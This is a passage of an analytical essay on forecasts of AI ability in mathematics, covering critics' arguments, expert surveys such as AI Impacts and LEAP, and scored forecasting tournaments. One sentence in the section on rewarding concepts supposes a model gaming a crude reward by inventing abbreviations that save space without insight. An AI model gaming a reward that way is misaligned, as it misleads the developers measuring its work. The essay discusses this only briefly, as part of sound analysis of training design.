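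Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treated Dreyfus's argument as a prediction about the methods of its time and judged it largely correct. Programs built from handwritten rules did run into the kind of trouble he described.

The best reply to Dreyfus is that later programmers stopped trying to write the rules down. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, so it can acquire a skill that nobody knows how to formalise. This answers his point about rules but not his point about bodies. However, language models have proved hard theorems without having bodies, so proving theorems, at least, does not require one. Mathematicians also differ widely in how they think, and some geometers cannot form mental images.

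The claim that creating concepts needs a body, even though proving theorems doesn't, would need its own evidence, because the failure of rule-based programs is little evidence either way. Dreyfus's argument gives no date. It correctly predicted that programs of a certain kind would stall.

### Do language models only recombine ideas?

Critics' most common objection in 2026 was specific to language models. Rafi and Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, sort AI's mathematical successes up to August into counterexamples and known techniques that nobody had thought to use on the problem. They put the unit distance result in the second group because it uses algebraic number theory on a question in geometry. They think an expert in that theory who looked for a counterexample would probably have found it, but no such expert had a reason to look. None of the successes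 needed an extensive new theory.

Critics can turn this observation into an argument that language models cannot, in principle, originate a concept. A language model learns from existing texts, the argument goes, so everything it produces is a combination of existing ideas, and a new concept is more than that. Rafi and Schneier report only what AI had not yet done, and they guess that it will become capable of this kind of creativity "sooner rather than later".

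The second premise is hard to defend. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the research group Epoch AI in early 2026 that a new technique is arguably a hundred different things put together in some way. He sees a continuum between applying a known technique and developing a new one. Poincaré similarly described invention as choosing among combinations.

The history of the concept of a group also makes the premise doubtful. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recounts how mathematicians tried for centuries to extend the quadratic formula to equations of higher degree. To prove that no general formula exists for degree five or higher, they needed to define a group of rearrangements of an equation's solutions. Groups later unified many subjects that had seemed unrelated. If this counts as recombination,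 then recombination can produce some of the best concepts in mathematics. Critics who think it doesn't count should state their rule for deciding what does before the next AI result appears.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested whether a machine can find a concept for itself. Euler conjectured in 1758 that for every solid with flat faces, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, because it has a hole through it.

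Mathematicians later explained the difference with homology, which uses algebra to count holes. Its Betti numbers count the separate pieces of a surface, the independent loops around its holes, and the cavities it encloses. Pieces minus loops plus cavities equals 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 for the cube and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 for the frame, the same results as counting vertices minus edges plus faces. The mathematician Michael Harris had proposed a similar challenge, in which a geometry program would try to rediscover the Euler characteristic from Euclid's axioms.

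The researchers gave their system basic linear algebra and tables showing how the vertices, edges and triangles of various surfaces fit together. It made conjectures about the data, tried to prove them and used the outcome to decide what to try next. It found both methods of counting and related them to each other. It identified the Betti numbers significantly more often when its conjectures had to be provable. Commercial language models did surprisingly badly on a similar task, even though their training had covered homology extensively.

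This is good evidence against the claim that no machine can arrive at a concept without being told it. But the researchers had already chosen the surfaces, supplied the tables used to calculate homology, and knew which concept to look for. Inventing homology originally required doing all of that too. The experiment also provides little evidence that language models can invent concepts, since the successful system can work without one. The language models' failure gives the critics some support, although it comes from one kind of task and from the models on sale at the time.

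As of November 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues knew of no AI system that had autonomously produced a concept as clear and important as homology or groups. Producing such a concept is a useful test for future systems, but it is very demanding, since nearly all human mathematicians would fail it too.

### The missing reward

A more promising argument is based on how companies train their models. Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University explains in Physics World that in standard reinforcement learning, a model gets a large bank of questions, generates many solutions and learns from those that people have labelled as most correct. Arora expects proof-checking software to replace the human labellers.

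Nobody has software that can judge definitions the way a proof checker judges proofs. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his best theorems, which took only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries were right. His real innovation was a pair of definitions, and their value became clear only through later use. If a proof checker needs an hour per proof, it can check 8,760 proofs one after another in a year, but if mathematicians need ten years to judge a definition, they can't finish judging even one in that time.

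The argument concludes that training will improve proving faster than theory building, so AI should get good at theory building later. We can test this prediction, unlike the claim that machines will never create theories. The record up to December 2026 fits the prediction, with many famous proofs by AI and little clear evidence of new theories. Aggarwal and colleagues also say that AI has been most successful at constructing mathematical objects where there is a direct way to measure how good an object is, which fits the argument too.

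A reward for correct proofs does not favor elegant ones, because Lean accepts a padded proof as readily as an elegant one. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows this. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called his figure of 250,000 pages for the written version a joke. The true length was about 60,000 pages, and he suspected that most of it was unnecessary.

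The missing reward may be only a temporary obstacle, however. A hard theorem sometimes requires a new concept, as the problem of solving equations required groups, so a system rewarded only for proofs may still learn to create concepts. Mathematicians already use proofs to judge new work, and *Math after AI* (2026) notes that solving an open problem is the easiest way to verify that work is both novel and interesting.

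Developers could also reward concepts more directly, for example by measuring how much a definition shortens the proofs of other theorems. A model could exploit a crude version of this measure by inventing abbreviations for long expressions, which save space without adding insight. Another option is to train a model to predict which old definitions mathematicians went on to use. This avoids a ten-year wait because the outcomes are already known, but a model that has read the later literature may remember them. Aggarwal and colleagues report that most attempts to make machines pose interesting conjectures have relied on experts' intuition about one problem, which makes them hard to use elsewhere.

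A slower pace in theory building would not prove that the missing reward is to blame, since there are other possible causes. Each one suggests a different way for the gap to close:

| Possible cause of the lag | What should close the gap |
|---|---|
| Training gives no reward for good concepts | A reliable measure of a concept's value |
| Theories take longer to develop than proofs | Systems that can work for months |
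| People mostly ask AI for proofs | Asking for definitions and theories |
| Mathematicians are slow to recognise a good theory | Time, even with no better AI |

The argument would be much weaker if a laboratory found a good reward for concepts but its systems still got no better at building theories. If the systems improved just by running for longer, the missing reward would not have been the main obstacle. No date follows from the argument alone, because the date depends on when someone finds a good enough substitute for mathematicians' judgement.

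Another version of the argument rests on a definition, so no experiment could refute it. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to asking what will happen to mathematics because the question treats mathematicians as spectators. He wants them to decide for themselves what mathematics is worth doing. If "interesting" means whatever people choose to care about, people will always have the last word on it. But a machine could still become better than any person at predicting what mathematicians will find interesting, and could suggest better questions to them.

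### Litt's list of obstacles

In the Epoch AI interview, Litt also listed what he would take as signs that AI could do high-quality research. He had seen none of them at that point:

- a new and interesting definition;
- research taste, such as asking a good question or conjecturing that some new phenomenon exists;
- the development of a theory;
- a new technique.

Litt also named two obstacles. Models could not yet do tasks that take a person six months, which he considered the biggest barrier to automating anything, including mathematics. They also could not get to know a new mathematical object by playing with it, as people do. He gave the example of Peter Scholze's theory of Gestalten, a new kind of space. A model could look up the paper, but Litt thought it would need new training before it could work with the idea.

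This part of Litt's list is easy to test, because anyone can give a model a definition newer than its training data and see what the model does with it. If Axiom Math's provers did much of the work of extending the Riemann proof's method, the obstacle has already shrunk since Litt described it. The chains of theta lifts in the Riemann proof are also a plausible example of the new technique he was looking for, although Alpöge supplied part of the idea.

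In the same interview, Litt made the more definite forecast that AI would solve none of the Millennium Prize Problems autonomously in the next ten years. He expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need objects and theories that did not yet exist. OpenAI announced its AI-generated Navier–Stokes solution within the year. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Litt had by then conceded a bet about AI and top mathematics journals.

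Litt returned to the subject in September with a shorter list in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026). He wrote that AI systems were "arguably" still worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining mathematics. He advised mathematicians not to reorganise their profession around these skills, because AI was improving faster than universities could adapt.

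## Surveys of experts

Litt's forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems was one mathematician's opinion. In a survey, many people answer the same question, so their individual errors can partly cancel out. Polls of AI researchers go back at least to one that Donald Michie described in 1973 (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*). In 2016, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of the research organisation AI Impacts began asking about particular mathematical tasks.

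### Three surveys of machine-learning researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which was sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and drew 352 responses. AI Impacts repeated the survey in summer 2022 with about 740 respondents. The third round, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

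Fewer people considered mathematics than these totals suggest, because each respondent saw only four randomly chosen tasks. In 2016, 45 people answered the question about the Putnam competition and 31 answered the one about theorems. In 2023, each task received about 250 answers, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The respondents were experts in machine learning, and probably few had much experience of mathematical research.

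Three of the tasks concern mathematics:

- **Putnam competition:** do as well as the best human entrants in this contest for undergraduates, whose problems have known but very difficult solutions.
- **Publishable theorems:** "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove".
- **Long-standing open problem** (added in 2023): given a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, solve one without more human input.

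Half the respondents got the fixed-probability wording and gave the number of years until the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the fixed-year wording and gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve of rising probability to each person's three answers, averaged all the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

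That year is the aggregate forecast, which differs from the median answer, the date the middle respondent gave. People quote both. The medians below come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

| Task | Median, 2016 | Median, 2022 | Aggregate, 2016 | Aggregate, 2023 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2050 | by 2033 | late 2025 |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | about 2060 | 2045 | disputed |
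| Long-standing open problem | not asked | not asked | not asked | 2050 | 2026 |

The Putnam date is fairly clear. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, in which the best student scored 90. Those problems were already public, so the model might have seen solutions. A month later Axiom Math's prover solved all twelve problems from the 2025 competition, although it needed longer than the students had for some. The 2016 forecast was about 25 years too late, and the 2022 median was off by only a year or two.

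The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in OpenAI's October 2026 release best matches the open-problem milestone, because the model worked from a list with little human guidance. The Riemann hypothesis is more famous but a worse match, because Alpöge guided Claude for weeks. In 2023, researchers gave even odds that AI would reach this milestone by 2050, and it took three years.

The errors are slightly larger than the table shows, because in the survey a task counted as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. A task that a laboratory did in October 2026 may therefore have been feasible by late 2025.

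### Can AI already produce publishable theorems?

A generous judge could say that the second task was also achieved in October 2026, since some of the results in OpenAI's release would be strong candidates for any journal. It is harder to establish that the model does this "routinely", because it made publishable progress on only about 9% of the list, although few mathematicians could do as well on other people's open problems.

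The requirement to generate the theorems is the main obstacle. People gave the October model its problems. Claude's byproduct in August is a better example of a system finding its own result, but it is only one case. A judge could also count the many intermediate theorems a system must formulate during a long proof. A stricter judge would want theorems that mathematicians value for their own sake, and there is little evidence of those.

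The respondents also seem to have got the order wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to generate and prove publishable theorems in 22 years, and to solve a famous open problem in 27. AI solved the open problem first, unless one accepts the generous reading. So we cannot correct the forecast for theorems by making all the dates earlier by the same amount. The respondents may have assumed that a system able to solve a Millennium Prize Problem could easily do ordinary research, as a human mathematician of that quality usually could.

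### How the answers changed

Between 2016 and 2022, the median date moved 24 years earlier for the Putnam competition and 29 years earlier for publishable theorems. No other task's date moved as far. Alexander calculates that the date for the typical task moved three years later, so after six years the respondents thought it was only three years closer. He suggests that people often choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, and would choose much the same number whenever they were asked. This can't fully explain the mathematical forecasts, because their dates moved much earlier.

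*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, reports a smaller survey from 2019. The 296 researchers surveyed expected many milestones earlier than the 2016 respondents had. But many of the questions had new wording, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes, so it is hard to include the answers in a trend across the surveys.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out, and the aggregate date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. But Grace and colleagues found an average difference close to zero between the two years' forecasts for publishable theorems. The table's 2037 and 2045 are a median and an aggregate, so they do not show that researchers became more pessimistic. Researchers apparently came to think that AI in general was advancing faster, but not that it would produce mathematics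 any sooner.

Accurate forecasts in one survey did not mean accurate forecasts in the next. When Alexander graded the 2016 medians in 2023, AI had achieved six tasks earlier than predicted and six later. The 2022 forecasts were much worse. AI achieved nine tasks earlier than respondents predicted and none later, and it had already achieved some of the nine when they answered. ChatGPT achieved five of the tasks three months after the survey, and respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years. Their Putnam forecast was one of the better ones.

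### The effect of wording

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked when AI would match the best Putnam entrants, using two wordings that should have given the same answer but did not. The median date for a 50% chance was 35 years away (2051) with the fixed-probability wording and 50 years away (2066) with the fixed-year wording.

Respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of producing publishable theorems answered in 50 years. Those asked for the probability within a fixed number of years gave 40% within 50 years, which puts even odds after 2066. The second group also gave AI a 5% chance of completing the Putnam task within ten years, and it did so in that time. On that question alone, their logarithmic score (lower is better) would be 3.0, against 0.69 for someone who said 50%.

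The wording of the question affected the forecasts again in 2023. Experts expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 34 years when asked with the fixed-year wording, and in 17 years when asked with the fixed-probability wording. Grace and colleagues average the two because nobody knows which is more accurate. The fixed-probability forecast was closer on the Putnam question, but it was still off by about 25 years, so that result gives little reason to prefer the fixed-probability wording.

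Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. Respondents gave even odds that AI could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, the 69-year gap mentioned earlier. Before answering, those who got the occupation question had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The largest group of answers, 91, fell under "Computer and Mathematical" occupations, a category that also includes programmers. In 2017, in notes on its first survey, AI Impacts warned about confusing tasks with jobs. That survey had asked about mathematical research as a task, and the same people would probably have given a later date for the job of mathematician.

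If changes in wording can move a forecast by decades, many respondents probably had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot. With a large sample, we can measure precisely how researchers answer a given question, but their average answer may still be far from the truth.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. This lets the institute track how individuals change their minds and score their forecasts as answers become known. By contrast, Grace's surveys mostly drew new people each time, and only about 45 of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016.

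*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. None of these groups consists of mathematicians. The institute also questioned 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their answers in writing, so they probably thought harder than Grace's respondents, who spent about 15 minutes on a long list of topics.

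One of the panel's mathematical questions was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days each. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%.

Another question was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. The median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the 2040 chance below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%.

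If the chance per year stayed constant between 2030 and 2040, the median LEAP forecast would pass 50% in about 2037, thirteen years earlier than in Grace's 2023 survey. Some of that difference arises because LEAP counted substantial help to human mathematicians, while Grace's respondents had to imagine a system working without further human input.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP also described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. Experts predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The first version of the report incorrectly described these figures as the experts' estimates of the probability of each scenario.

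Critics pointed out in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that "rapid" will win the vote. The two quantities are the same only if the panel is sure to be unanimous.

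One of the report's authors defended the format by arguing that a later vote gives the question a definite answer, so the institute can reward accurate predictions. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't justify reporting the answers as each scenario's probability. In December 2025 the institute corrected the wording to state that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

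The scenarios also combine abilities that need not advance together. In the slow scenario, AI still rarely finds new and workable solutions to hard problems in 2030, while household robots can make coffee in some homes. By the end of 2026, AI had already gone well beyond that description in mathematics. A panellist who has to choose one scenario for all abilities cannot report that some are advancing faster than others.

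The correction does not affect the Millennium Prize forecast, because the experts estimated the probability of a mathematical event instead of predicting one another's votes.

### Has a Millennium Prize Problem been solved?

In September 2026, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, AI did what the LEAP question describes, in the ordinary sense of the words. The flow in that solution breaks down only while an outside force acts on it, but the official statement of the problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute, allows a smooth force in a proof of breakdown. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster made heavy use of AI in a proof that removed the force.

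The Riemann hypothesis is an even clearer case of substantial assistance. According to Alpöge, Claude supplied important ideas as well as technical work. His guidance would count against the proof under Grace's wording, but not under LEAP's.

A stricter judge could wait for the Clay institute to award a prize. Its rules require publication, then at least two years for mathematicians to examine and accept the solution. Nothing could therefore count before 2028, and the Riemann proof still had no written version for human readers in early December 2026. But an award before the end of 2030 is possible, so this standard might delay a "yes" without changing the answer for that deadline.

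### What the early success tells us about the forecast

A single success does not discredit a 20% forecast, but this event happened more than four years before the deadline, which makes it more surprising than an event with a 20% chance.

We can estimate how much more with a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Spreading a 20% chance evenly over the five and a half years to the end of 2030 gives a hazard rate of about 4% a year. The chance of a solution by September 2026, little more than a year after the panel began, would then be 4% to 5%. The median expert's figure was probably lower, because the forecasts for 2030 and 2040 imply the rate would rise to about 7% a year in the 2030s.

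The same calculation can compare the optimists with the pessimists. An expert who gave 81% by 2040, spread evenly, would have given about 12% to a solution by September 2026, while one who gave 30% would have given less than 3%. The early success was therefore over four times as likely under the optimist's forecast. Someone who initially trusted both equally should now be about 80% confident in the optimist. But the date would have surprised even the optimist, so the upper end of the panel's range was probably too cautious too.

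The Riemann proof adds less evidence than an independent success would. It came ten weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, from the same generation of AI systems, and used an idea from OpenAI's October release.

Surveying a different group would probably not have produced better forecasts. On most LEAP questions where the groups disagreed, superforecasters and the public expected less progress than the experts. Murphy and colleagues found few differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The leaders of the big AI companies expected much faster progress than any of these groups. They were more accurate about mathematics, although they were making broader claims about human-level AI and had a commercial interest in optimism.

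## Forecasting tournaments with scored answers

Few of the people in these surveys learned how accurate they had been. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers set the questions and deadlines in advance, record the forecasts and score them once the answers are known, sometimes paying prizes for accuracy. Many of the questions on AI are about benchmarks, because test scores leave little room for dispute. Three contests with questions on mathematics began in 2021, 2022 and 2024.

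### Steinhardt's contest on competition problems

MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. When researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in early 2021, the best model solved about 7% of them. Clark (2021), in issue 240 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, called the benchmark "unbeatable" and described it as an area where just making models bigger doesn't help. *Language models surprised us* (Cotra and Piper, 2023) recounts that the benchmark's creators had reached much the same conclusion. Computer science students scored between 40% and 90%, but they had only an hour for twenty problems and had to calculate by hand, so their scores may have made the problems look harder than they were.

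In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, the professor whose group built the MATH benchmark, ran a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters compete for prizes. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on MATH by 30 June of each of the next four years. They predicted 12.7% for 2022 and considered a score above 20% extremely unlikely. They predicted 52% for 2025, which Steinhardt thought was surprisingly high. He wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%.

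The record in June 2022 was 50.3%, set by Minerva, a Google model. Cotra and Piper point out that Google published the result one day before the deadline. If Google had published two days later, the record at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been six points too high instead of 38 points too low. A single deadline is therefore a poor measure of how wrong the forecasters were, but they had clearly underestimated progress by the next one. They had predicted 21% for June 2023, and the record by then was 69.6%.

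Low effort might explain some of this, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, whose members could enter any range they liked. They gave only about a 25% chance that the record score would be above 50.3% by 2026.

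The contest covered three other benchmarks. Progress was slower than the forecasters expected on one of them, which tests whether image classifiers can correctly label pictures that have been deliberately altered to cause errors.

### The second round of forecasts

Steinhardt made his own forecast in July 2022, less than three weeks after Minerva's jump. He and his research group spent an hour listing what might raise the score, looking up past rates of progress and comparing their guesses. His median forecast for June 2023 was 73%, with an 80% chance of a score between 55% and 90% (Steinhardt, 2022, *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*). The actual score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had expected slightly too much progress.

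A forecast can also be right for the wrong reasons. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reviewed his reasoning as well as his numbers. He had named most of the sources of improvement and guessed roughly how much each would add, but he had forgotten that newer models would learn from more data and had not considered that a new model could be worse than Minerva in some respects. He judged his reasoning "good but not great", which is a better guide to whether to trust his next forecast than the percentile alone.

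For the same score, the crowd on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, gave a median forecast of 74%. Hypermind's forecasters gave 64.1%, even after seeing Minerva. Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd about level with himself and put Hypermind last, mainly because its forecast was far off on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. The ranking is weak because it rests on only two benchmarks.

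Metaculus users also predicted 83% for 2024 and 88% for 2025. Another question on the site, Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, gives the best score by 1 January 2025 as 94.8%. A record can only rise, so these figures put limits on the outcomes for the last two deadlines:

| Deadline (30 June) | Forecast in 2021 | Forecast in July 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
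| 2022 | 12.7% (above 20% extremely unlikely) | – | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 73% (range 55% to 90%), Steinhardt | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | 83%, Metaculus | 69.6% to 94.8% |
| 2025 | 52% (range about 40% to 60%) | 88%, Metaculus | at least 94.8% |

The 2022 forecasts were far better than the 2021 ones, but the remaining error for 2025 is larger than it looks because scores cannot go above 100%. A forecast of 88% leaves 12% of the problems unsolved, and at most 5.2% actually were, less than half as many.

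Even a benchmark score can be disputed. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs scored 84.3% on MATH, almost 15 points above the record without such tools. The original rules did not clearly settle whether this should count, and people commenting on Steinhardt's results disagreed. One of them, who had helped collect the human scores, objected that a program can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers. Others replied that a computer program should be free to use a calculator.

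### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest of the three contests by number of questions ran from June to October 2022 and mostly covered other topics. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters to predict risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants argued with one another and could revise their forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

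One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The Brier penalties for this question are:

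- superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955
- experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835
- someone who said 50%: (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25

Both groups received close to the maximum penalty of 1. The experts' penalty was only slightly smaller, although they thought the medal almost four times as likely. The logarithmic score separates the groups more clearly, at 3.77 for the superforecasters and 2.45 for the experts.

These penalties would look less damning if the medal were one of many unlikely events in the tournament and none of the others had happened. A forecast of 2.3% has a Brier penalty only 0.007 lower than one of 8.6% if the event doesn't happen, but 0.119 higher if it does. The lower forecast scores better overall only if more than 17 such events fail to happen for every one that does.

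The other AI results suggest that the medal was not a stray piece of bad luck. On three benchmarks, language models also scored well above what the participants had expected. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
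| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Giving a low probability to the test score that occurs is a smaller error than giving the same probability to a yes-or-no event that occurs. A forecaster has to divide 100% among all the possible scores, so even a good forecast may give a modest share to the correct one. The comparison between the groups is still fair because both faced the same possibilities.

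If the four outcomes were independent, their combined probability would be about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', the product of the ratios between the two columns. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to three. The experts probably understood the prospects for AI better, but four related questions are not enough to measure how much better.

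The superforecasters were slow to take in news. Minerva reached 50.3% on MATH in the summer of the tournament, yet in the first stage they gave only a 5% chance that the record would be above 55% in 2024. Steinhardt acknowledges that some of them may have run out of time. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, and one participant cited the result of Steinhardt's 2021 contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

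### Was it general caution about technology?

The tournament's climate questions count against the idea that the superforecasters were simply sceptical of new technology, because both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

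Experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect enthusiasm for their subject, as well as knowledge of it. However, the experts in the two fields were different people, and two fields are too few to establish a pattern.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done badly on the mathematical questions, since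 it predicts no Olympiad medal and no improvement on MATH.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median does little to reduce the error when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as the participants did on the Olympiad.

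The direction of the error can also change over time. An analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, mentions a July 2021 count of 64 questions with known answers. That count found weak, inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred. A year later, forecasters were making large errors by underestimating progress. Adding a fixed correction to every forecast would therefore be risky, because a correction that suited one period could make the next period's forecasts worse.

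### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the publication AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports 421 respondents after AI Digest's staff filtered the data. Most had heard of the survey through social media or the publication's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

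On FrontierMath, the benchmark of very hard problems that also featured in LEAP, their median forecast was 40%. The outcome was 40.7%. Epoch AI compares this with the other results, which include benchmarks for repairing software (SWE-bench Verified), operating a computer (OSWorld) and finding security flaws (Cybench):

| Question | Level when forecasting began | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
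| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The respondents underestimated cybersecurity by 20 points and overestimated software repair by 7. Their revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Their baseline of $4.7 billion was several months out of date, but even from a corrected baseline of about $6.4 billion, the doubling or tripling that many of them expected would have given at most $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

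The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. The combined median was accurate because these errors nearly cancelled out.

The respondents' starting figure of 24% was also high. It came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the final score came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was about 18.7%. On Epoch AI's tests alone, the score rose by about 22 points during 2025. Respondents who started from 24% and forecast 40% had expected a rise of 16 points.

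Knowing more did not guarantee a better forecast. In May 2025, an Epoch AI researcher wrote that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. The researcher later decided that o3 had influenced the prediction too much.

About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 76.5% of the time for FrontierMath, 87% for software repair, 57.7% for revenue and about 77% across all questions. The overall figure is close to 80%, but it is limited evidence of good calibration because the 906 ranges covered only seven questions, and a surprise such as the growth in revenue made many respondents' ranges miss at once.

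### Why the 2025 forecasts were better

Looking only a year ahead and knowing the current score on every benchmark helped the respondents, but these advantages cannot fully explain their results. Hypermind's forecasters in 2021 also knew the current score on MATH and had a first deadline less than a year away, yet they missed by 38 points.

A better explanation is that nobody in 2021 had yet seen a model make fast progress on MATH. By contrast, Steinhardt made his successful forecast just after Minerva, and many of the AI Digest respondents made theirs just after o3. The respondents who answered before o3 guessed too low, as the Hypermind forecasters had. In these few cases, people forecast the year after a jump fairly well but did not foresee the jump. That is discouraging for forecasts of theory building, where mathematicians have not yet seen an undisputed first jump.

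The respondents had also chosen to take part. People who read a newsletter about AI and volunteer to forecast it probably follow the subject more closely than the average researcher, and this group was unusually inclined to expect rapid change. Their optimism does not explain all their errors, since they overestimated progress in software repair but underestimated revenue. Measuring the effect of self-selection would require asking a random sample of researchers the same questions on the same dates.

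Beliefs about the distant future made little difference to accuracy over one year. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but chance could easily produce a gap that small. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions with answers had almost no correlation with beliefs about risks up to 2100. Accurately forecasting next year's benchmark results is therefore a weak reason to trust someone's date for when humans will lose their edge in mathematical invention.

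### Rare, distant and unmeasured events

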